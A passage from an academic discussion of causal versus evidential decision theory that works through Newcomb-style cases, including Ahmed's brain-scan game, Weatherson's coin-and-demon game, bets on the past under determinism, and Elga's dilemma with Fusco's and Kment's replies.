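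Ahmed's boxes are a better target than the right-hand path. At p = 0.5 the agent is equally likely to take either box, so neither choice is a sign that something has gone wrong. A critic could still object that her choice depends partly on a hidden influence, her signature.

### When evidential decision theory loses

Followers of EDT also lose predictably in some cases. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a game in which a player sees how a fair coin has landed and then announces "Up" or "Down". A demon, who can't see the coin, hears the announcement and guesses how it landed. The demon has also predicted, almost perfectly, what she would announce after each result. If her announcement gives him no useful information or surprises him, he guesses at random. The player receives the following amounts:

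| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, she should obviously announce Up. After tails, EDT compares what she would get from each announcement if the demon had predicted it. If she announces Down, he correctly guesses tails and she gets 44. If she announces Up, he guesses at random and she gets 34 on average, so EDT recommends Down. Her announcement then always reveals the coin, so she gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42.

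Gallow's version of CDT also gives weight to what she would get if the demon had predicted the other announcement. After tails, Up yields 40 in that case and Down yields 22. Since 34 + 40 is greater than 22 + 44, the theory recommends Up. She therefore announces Up whatever the coin shows, and the demon always has to guess. Her average is (400 + 40 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127.

This result doesn't support CDT in general, because some other versions agree with EDT after tails. Weatherson argues against the claim that EDT must be better because its followers get richer in Newcomb's problem, but he doesn't claim to refute EDT itself. If the prize of 400 were below 60, followers of EDT would earn more in his game too, but the size of that prize has no bearing on what to do after tails, the only point at which the two theories differ.

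Ian Wells earlier described a case in which followers of EDT end up poorer because they pay to restrict their own later choice. Ahmed objected that followers of EDT and CDT expect to choose differently later, so they don't face the same decision. Weatherson answers that the same is true in Newcomb's problem, where one-boxers expect to find a million dollars and two-boxers don't. In Weatherson's own game, followers of both theories have the same beliefs when the coin lands tails.

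*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) gives an example closer to Ahmed's. Captors toss a fair coin and will torture their prisoner, John, if it lands tails. A light then flashes in each of two rounds. If the coin landed tails, the light is red with probability 0.9 and otherwise green. If it landed heads, these probabilities are reversed. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure any later flash is also red. The captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he would make the same choice each time he saw red. He has just seen a red light.

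Paying can't affect the coin, so CDT recommends keeping the dollar. EDT recommends paying. To see why, suppose that 200 prisoners go through this, 100 after heads and 100 after tails. If none of them pays, they see 200 red flashes in total, 180 of them after tails. A red flash therefore means a 90 per cent chance of torture.

If they all pay whenever they see red, there are 189 red flashes after tails and 29 after heads. A red flash then means only an 86.7 per cent chance of torture (189/218), which is good enough news to be worth $1 to John. But the captors torture 100 of the 200 prisoners whether or not the prisoners pay. Those who pay see more red flashes, which makes each flash a weaker sign of torture.

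The calculation depends on how John should reason when he doesn't know which round he is in. On a minority view, John learns from seeing red only that he sees red at least once, and EDT then gives him no reason to pay. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid this problem by using a second coin to decide whether the bright flash or the dim one comes first. John then never sees two identical flashes, and they say that all the main theories of such reasoning support the 86.7 per cent figure. They concede that EDT would plausibly give different advice if John had to make a ratifiable choice, but object that this requirement sometimes rules out every option.

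This case is awkward for an evidential decision theorist who relies on the central premise of *Frustration and Delay*. John gives up a dollar even though keeping it would not affect anything else he cares about. If this kind of loss shows that CDT is wrong, it should count against EDT too.

Lower earnings alone don't refute a theory because, as Oesterheld and Conitzer note, a decision problem could reward people for following a different one. A loss is stronger evidence against a theory when the agent could have avoided it and had the same opportunities as those who did better. Both conditions hold for people who decline Ahmed's cash and for prisoners who pay, but if Lewis is right, they don't both hold for two-boxers in Newcomb's problem.

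Even a certain and avoidable loss may not show that any particular choice was irrational. In Spencer's variant of Newcomb Insurance, a follower of CDT can lose $15 for certain although a different pair of choices would have gained her $25, yet Spencer considers both of her choices rational. To object to CDT on the basis of a predictable loss, a critic also needs a principle that identifies the mistaken choice. Spencer uses the Guaranteed Principle, and Ahmed uses his premise about free money.

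## When a stipulated correlation should be believed

An agent can foresee the losses in these cases only if she believes that the correlation applies to her. In a thought experiment we can stipulate that she believes it, but a real person would need a reason, and there are three she might have. She might know how often the predictor was right about earlier players. She might know that some mechanism, such as a brain state, fixes her chance of choosing each option. Or the correlation might follow from the content of a proposition, in which case it holds however unusual she is. Ahmed has used all three. The earlier version of *Frustration and Delay* relies on a success rate, the later version on a chance, and another of his arguments on a bet about the past.

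### Success rates and reference classes

Suppose 10,000 people have played Ahmed's game, and the scan was right about 9,900 of them. All 100 mistakes were among 200 people who reasoned about the problem the way the agent does. So the scan is 99 per cent accurate overall but only 50 per cent accurate for people who reason as she does. If she knows this, she should use the lower figure, because it comes from the players who most resemble her. Philosophers call such a group a reference class.

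With p = 0.5, the choice of reference class changes what CDT recommends:

| | Accuracy of 99% | Accuracy of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Causal utility of either box | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Causal utility of the cash option | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| News value of either box | $10,000 | $500,000 |
| News value of the cash option | $11,000 | $501,000 |

At 50 per cent, she should take the $1,000 on both theories. Both also favour taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor is right half the time, since taking both then has a news value of $501,000 and taking one has a news value of $500,000.

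Few people can exempt themselves in this way. If the predictor's overall accuracy is R, the players it predicts with 50 per cent accuracy can make up at most 2(1 − R) of the total. When R is 0.99, that is 2 per cent. In Ahmed's television game, the followers of CDT who decline the cash are about a third of all contestants. If the scan did no better than chance with that third, its overall accuracy couldn't exceed 83 per cent. So a contestant who knows that the overall figure is 99 per cent can't dismiss it because she follows CDT. To dismiss it, she would have to belong to a much smaller group and have some evidence of the scan's accuracy for that group.

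*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) defines Newcomb's problem partly by the condition that nothing the agent knows about herself, including how her deliberation is going, should change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy given her choice.

This condition is hard to guarantee, because people know a great deal about themselves that no predictor knows. Neal calculates how much such private knowledge should matter. In one of his models, a predictor who is right 70 per cent of the time sorts people into two equally common categories. The agent also has a trait that one person in five shares and the predictor ignores. She has no idea how the trait affects people's choices. Her estimate of the predictor's accuracy should then fall to about 56 per cent, because a method that works for the whole population is more likely to work for the majority than for her minority. That is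 still above the 50.05 per cent at which the two theories start to disagree in Newcomb's problem, so being unusual doesn't by itself make the prediction irrelevant to her.

### How the prediction works

An agent has less reason to think she is an exception when she knows a chance than when she knows only a success rate. If she knows that her own brain state gives her a 0.99 chance of ending up with a particular box, the scan's record with other people no longer matters. Lewis held that an agent's credence should match a chance she knows, unless she has evidence about the result that the chance doesn't reflect. But she needs a reason to believe in the mechanism, and her evidence will probably be its record with other people, so she again has to ask whether she resembles them.

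Some philosophers have doubted that any mechanism could produce the stipulated correlation. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that no conceivable situation satisfies everything Newcomb's problem seems to require. Bermúdez challenged those who use the problem against EDT to describe a case in full and explain how a rational agent could have the necessary conditional credences.

Neal takes up this challenge by describing a predictor who sorts people into categories. Suppose that 5 per cent of people in a category containing 80 per cent of the population take one box, and that 55 per cent of the remaining people do. A predictor who always forecasts the more common choice in a person's category will be right about 73 per cent of one-boxers and 89 per cent of two-boxers. If he instead forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and a random 14 per cent of the larger one, he will be right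 about 77 per cent of both. This requires only existing technology, although to learn the proportions the predictor would have to deceive many people into thinking they faced a real and accurate predictor.

A stipulated correlation should be believed only if the agent doesn't know too much about how the predictor makes its predictions. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019), in which the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. Her classmates have just scoffed at someone for taking one box, so she can work out that the predictor expects her to take both and has left the opaque box empty. Her choice gives her no further evidence about its contents, so she should take both boxes according to EDT as well as CDT. Her choice would still be correlated with the prediction if the predictor sorted people by something she doesn't know about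 herself, such as her brain volume or a gene variant.

Ahmed's game could work in the same way. Suppose half the population has one variant of a gene, and 60 per cent of them end up with Box A. The other half has a second variant, and 60 per cent of them end up with Box B. The organisers test each contestant without telling her the result, and put the million in the box she is more likely to leave. With c = 0.6, CDT still recommends declining the cash. Contestants win the million 40 per cent of the time whether they take the cash or decline it. A causalist who rejects near-perfect prediction as fantasy must therefore still answer this modest version of the case. It is less striking, because it is no longer true that almost everyone who declines goes home with nothing, but Ahmed's premise about free money applies equally.

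Neal thinks a predictor could be almost perfect only by simulating the agent's thoughts. If the simulation were conscious, she couldn't tell whether she was the original person or the simulation. If she were the simulation, her choice would cause the prediction, so he argues that CDT recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem after all. If the scan in Ahmed's game worked this way, the player's choice might help determine where the organisers put the million. CDT's calculation for declining the cash would then no longer apply, because it treats the location of the million as beyond her influence.

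Ahmed's scan detects a short-lived brain signature instead, so his agent doesn't have this worry. But it is hard to see how such a signature could predict a choice she will make more than five minutes later, after thinking the problem through. The philosopher Peter Slezak proposed basing Newcomb's problem on brain activity 350 to 400 milliseconds before a person is aware of her decision. Neal dismisses this because it leaves her no time to deliberate after the prediction. Ahmed allows time for deliberation, but he then needs a signature whose influence survives whatever she thinks in the meantime.

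### Lu's objection to uncanny correlation

In Dicing with Death, an agent can pay for a coin toss that Death can't foresee. Lu similarly asks how Death could predict the agent's own choice of city so well. One explanation is that he fits statistical models to her past behaviour. But meeting Death is unlike anything in her past, and if she had survived many such meetings, she would have reason to doubt his skill. The other explanation is that he simulates her reasoning. But under CDT, her reasoning ends in a tie between the two cities, and Lu argues that a simulation could get no further. If she can't foresee which city she will pick, it is unclear how Death could. Lu concludes that the case may not be a genuine decision problem, because an agent facing a genuine one must be able to believe coherently that she is in it.

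These objections are weaker against *Frustration and Delay*. Contestants survive the game, so the organisers can build up a record. And a tie in the agent's reasoning needn't make her choice unpredictable. As Neal notes, a person who is indifferent between two options may choose through an unconscious bias, and a scan might detect it even if she couldn't.

Some ways of breaking a tie would be much harder to foresee. In Neal's example, someone adds up the digits of her phone number and chooses according to whether the total is even. To predict this, the scan would have to pick up both the method and its result before she had thought of either. An agent who breaks the tie like this has good reason to doubt that the usual 99 per cent applies to her.

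Lu also tries to explain away the appeal of paying for the coin, using two stories about a penalty kick. In both, the goalkeeper saves 99 per cent of penalties, and the kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of her kick but leaves a small scar on her hand. In the first story, the goalkeeper watches her movements to see which way she will kick. The gadget stops this from working, and CDT recommends using it. In the second, he picks a side when she steps onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks that the gadget would then scar her without helping her score, and that people who favour the coin toss are wrongly imagining something like the goalkeeper who watches.

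An evidential decision theorist will reject this verdict about the second story. If the goalkeeper really saves 99 per cent of penalties with his eyes closed, and the gadget is as unpredictable as Death's coin, then about 50 in 100 kickers who use it will score, compared with 1 in 100 of those who don't. The explanation also doesn't fit Ahmed's $1,000. Someone who wants to take the money doesn't need to imagine that taking it will upset the prediction, because the chance of winning the million is the same either way.

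### What the wording leaves open

The phrase "a highly accurate predictor" doesn't specify what the predictor responds to. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) makes the possibilities explicit by writing Newcomb's problem as a set of equations, each giving the causes of one variable. The agent's act can't affect the prediction, which came earlier. But she may already have followed a particular decision theory by then, and this could have affected the prediction if the predictor measured her eye movements or neural activity, but not if he used only her age, sex and education.

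Sjölander then asks which theory a policy-maker should impose on a whole population. Assume that everyone has correct beliefs about the problem and that the predictor is accurate enough for followers of EDT to take one box. Let Δ be the probability that he predicts two-boxing if everyone follows CDT, minus that probability if everyone follows EDT. People earn more on average under CDT if:

Δ < 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.001

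If the predictor uses only age, sex and education, Δ is zero and each person earns $1,000 more under CDT than under EDT. If his predictions follow the imposed theory perfectly, Δ is 1 and each person earns $999,000 more under EDT.

This test measures the effects of following a theory, so it doesn't settle which choice is rational once the boxes are full. A two-boxer can agree that she would be richer if she had always been a one-boxer. But the model does show that a predictor might be right about 99 per cent of people as they are now and still fail badly once a policy changed how they made decisions.

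With p = 0.5 and c = 0.99, the same test favours EDT by $1,000 a person in Ahmed's game. This holds whether or not contestants' decision theory affects their signatures, as long as the scan is equally accurate under both policies. But if the scan were even 0.1 percentage points less accurate for followers of CDT, their extra wins would make up for the lost $1,000. Ahmed can stipulate equal accuracy, but an observer would need tens of thousands of contestants of each kind to confirm it.

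### A bet on the past

Some correlations don't depend on a record or a predictor. *Causal Decision Theory is false* explains in detail a bet that Ahmed devised to exploit this. Billy asks Suzie to choose between two bets on P, the proposition that the state of the world yesterday was such as to cause her to take Bet 2 now.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Suzie wins $10 | Suzie loses $1 |
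| Bet 2 | Suzie wins $1 | Suzie loses $10 |

Suzie is a soft determinist. She believes that the past and the laws of nature together determine what she will do, and that she nevertheless chooses freely. Since she can't influence yesterday, she can't influence whether P is true. Bet 1 pays $9 more than Bet 2 in either column, so it dominates Bet 2. If r is her credence in P, the causal utilities are:

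U(Bet 1) = 10r − (1 − r) = 11r − 1

U(Bet 2) = r − 10(1 − r) = 11r − 10

CDT therefore recommends Bet 1 whatever r is. But if she takes Bet 1, yesterday's state can't have caused her to take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, determinism implies that yesterday's state caused her to, so P is true and she wins $1. She can work this out before she chooses.

Suzie can't reply that she might be an exception, because the correlation follows from determinism and the content of P. Nor does she have to believe anything outlandish, since many sensible people are soft determinists. By contrast, Jeffrey once remarked that only a "space cadet" could seriously believe in a supernatural predictor who had rewarded his next act.

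A causalist might object that two of the four outcomes in the table are impossible. If we remove them, Suzie chooses between losing $1 and winning $1, and CDT recommends Bet 2. *Causal Decision Theory is false* replies that CDT doesn't permit this. CDT weights both rows by the same credence in P, so all four outcomes count as long as she is unsure whether P is true. To ignore the impossible outcomes, she would have to evaluate each bet on the supposition that she takes it, as EDT does.

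Giving up determinism doesn't help either. Suppose the laws only fix probabilities, and let Q be a proposition about the distant past. Suzie must choose between two new bets. The first wins $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if it is false. The second wins $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if it is false. Her credence in Q should be 0.2 given that she takes the first bet and 0.8 given that she takes the second. The first bet dominates, because it leaves her $2 better off than the second whether or not Q is true. But given those credences, the first bet loses 20 cents on average, while the second gains 20 cents.

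*Causal Decision Theory is false* says CDT goes wrong by using too broad a reference class. Imagine an oracle says Roger Federer will win 95 per cent of his future matches against Rafael Nadal, but that Nadal will win all those on clay. Someone betting on a clay match should ignore the 95 per cent. On this view, CDT makes the same mistake as a bettor who relies on that figure, because it evaluates Bet 1 by how it would do in a range of possible situations, most of which Suzie knows aren't actual.

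The bet is a powerful objection to CDT, but it also creates a problem for the central premise of *Frustration and Delay*. According to that premise, an agent should not give up money when the only effect of taking it would be to make her richer. If "effect" means causal effect, the only effect of switching from Bet 2 to Bet 1 is to make Suzie $9 richer. So someone who thinks she should take Bet 2 can't rely on the causal reading of the premise for the $1,000.

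### Elga's dilemma and Fusco's reply

Adam Elga develops Ahmed's examples into a dilemma in *Confessions of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2022). Fusco sets out Elga's proof and replies to it in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*.

Suppose an agent is confident that a set of deterministic laws, D, is true. Let H be the proposition that the universe began in a state that, under D, leads her to raise her hand now. If D is true, she will raise her hand if and only if H is true. She faces two problems, and in each she either raises her hand or doesn't.

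- In the bet on the laws, she wins a prize for raising her hand if D is true, or the same prize for not raising it if D is false. Since she is confident of D, it seems that she should raise her hand.
- In the Newcomb problem, she gets $1,000,000 if H is true, whatever she does, and a small bonus if she doesn't raise her hand. She can't influence H, so CDT tells her not to raise it.

Elga proves that no single set of credences can support both choices. Write Cr_R for her credences on the supposition that she raises her hand and Cr_N for her credences on the supposition that she doesn't. Then:

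Cr_R(H) ≥ Cr_R(D) > Cr_N(not D) ≥ Cr_N(H)

The first step holds because if she raises her hand and D is true, H must be true. The middle step must hold if raising her hand is the better choice in the bet on the laws. The last step holds because if she doesn't raise her hand and H is true, D must be false. So H is more likely on the supposition that she raises her hand than on the supposition that she doesn't, and if the bonus is small enough, she should raise it in the Newcomb problem too. For example, if she is 90 per cent confident of D on both suppositions, raising her hand is worth at least $900,000, and not raising it is worth at most $100,000 plus the bonus.

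Under determinism, she could have acted differently only if the past had been different or something had broken the laws. Lewis's account of "what would have happened" keeps the past fixed and allows a tiny violation of the laws, so CDT still recommends two-boxing. But Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, shows that CDT then never ranks betting on a deterministic law above betting against it, however confident she is of the law. If we instead keep the laws fixed and let the past vary, CDT handles Suzie's bet and the bet on the laws correctly, but Kment constructs another bet on which it goes wrong.

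Fusco replies that the proof assumes the agent has the same credences in both problems when she acts. She may start with the same credences, but the prizes affect what she expects to do, which affects her confidence in H. In one of Fusco's examples, the agent lives in Hoboken and is 75 per cent confident that a predictor expects her to stay there. The predictor left $10 in Hoboken if he expected her to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if he expected her to go there. Staying has an expected value of $7.50 and going has an expected value of $3.75, so she becomes more and more confident that she will stay. In a Newcomb problem that offers a bonus for going to Secaucus, she would start with the same credences but become more and more confident that she will go.

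If a single movement of the agent's hand settles both of Elga's problems, Fusco adds their payoffs. Not raising her hand then dominates only if the bonus is larger than the prize in the bet on the laws. Otherwise, CDT doesn't require her to keep it down.

This reply shows that an agent with one set of initial credences can consistently make both choices. However, Elga's constraints still apply to her credences when she acts. Suppose that in the Newcomb problem she has become certain that she won't raise her hand and is 90 per cent confident of D. Her credence in H is then at most 0.1. For her to refuse to raise her hand however small the bonus, H must be no more likely on the supposition that she raises it. But on that supposition D requires H, so D is also at most 10 per cent likely. She must therefore believe that if she had raised her hand, the laws she now accepts would probably have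 been false. Lewis's account has the same consequence, but many people will find it as strange as the original dilemma.

### Kment's weighted assessment

Kment thinks the bets on the past support EDT and some Newcomb problems support CDT, and he proposes a theory that uses both. An agent should evaluate each option by assuming it is compatible with all the facts her decision doesn't affect. If those facts determine her choice, they are compatible only with the option she actually takes. Assuming that an option is compatible with them is then the same as assuming that she takes it, so she should use EDT. If the facts leave her choice open, she should use CDT. Her overall assessment is a weighted average of the two, with weights that depend on how confident she is that the facts determine her choice.

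Suzie is certain of determinism, so she gives EDT all the weight and takes Bet 2. Kment accepts that his theory conflicts with CDT in some Newcomb problems and that he must restrict the principle of dominance.

Unlike the fixed average of news value and causal utility that Nozick discussed, this one varies with the agent's beliefs. But it doesn't seem to help her collect both Newcomb's $1,000 and Ahmed's. In a simple version, the weight on EDT is her credence that facts beyond her influence determine her choice, and her other credences don't depend on this. As with the fixed average, most weights are too high for her to take both of Newcomb's boxes but too low for her to take Ahmed's cash. With p = 0.5, c = 0.99 and a weight of 0.9, each of Ahmed's boxes is worth 0.9 × $10,000 + 0.1 × $500,000 = $59,000, compared with $11,000 for the cash option. So an agent who is 90 per cent confident of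 determinism would turn down both payments.

Kment leaves several of Ahmed's and Spencer's apparent counterexamples to CDT for future work. In *Frustration and Delay*, it also seems that her advice shouldn't depend on whether determinism is true, because the scan is right 99 times out of 100 whether the remaining uncertainty comes from chance or from unmeasured causes.

### Rejecting a stipulation

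A causalist who doubts that anyone could reasonably believe the scan applies to them may want to reject Ahmed's case. The natural objection is that Ahmed asks what an agent should do if she believes the correlation, and saying that she shouldn't believe it doesn't answer him. The usual reply is that a theory of rational choice only has to apply to agents whose beliefs are rational. Lu argues similarly that if an agent's beliefs are inconsistent or leave too much out, even the best decision theory may not yield good advice for her. According to Fusco, Lewis seems to have denied on similar grounds that a Newcomb problem like Elga's is possible.

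The reply works when the stipulated beliefs contradict each other, as they do if an agent certain that she follows CDT accepts both p = 0.7 and c = 0.99. It works less well for beliefs that are consistent but poorly supported. In an experiment that Neal discusses, Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky (1992) told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choices in a small Newcomb problem with high accuracy. The program didn't exist, but the participants seem to have believed in it, and 65 per cent took one box. We can still ask whether that choice was sensible given what they believed. CDT can be used to answer that question as readily as EDT can, so its defenders can't claim that it doesn't apply to such people.

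Weak support for a stipulation is a reason to be careful with intuitions about the case. If readers can't see how a prediction could work, they may unconsciously replace it with something more familiar, such as a goalkeeper who is still watching. Ahmed wrote in 2014 that Newcomb's problem "never has faced and never will face any real person", and his own game is no more realistic. But the same caution applies when causalists argue against EDT from the judgement that one should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

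Anyone who rejects belief in the correlation as irrational must also show that the agent's evidence for it is poor. A contestant in Ahmed's television game could have spent years watching followers of CDT explain their calculations, decline the $1,000 and open an empty box. That is strong evidence that the scan works on people who reason as she does. If she accepts that it works and has no idea which box is full, then according to CDT, she should also decline the $1,000 and open a box.
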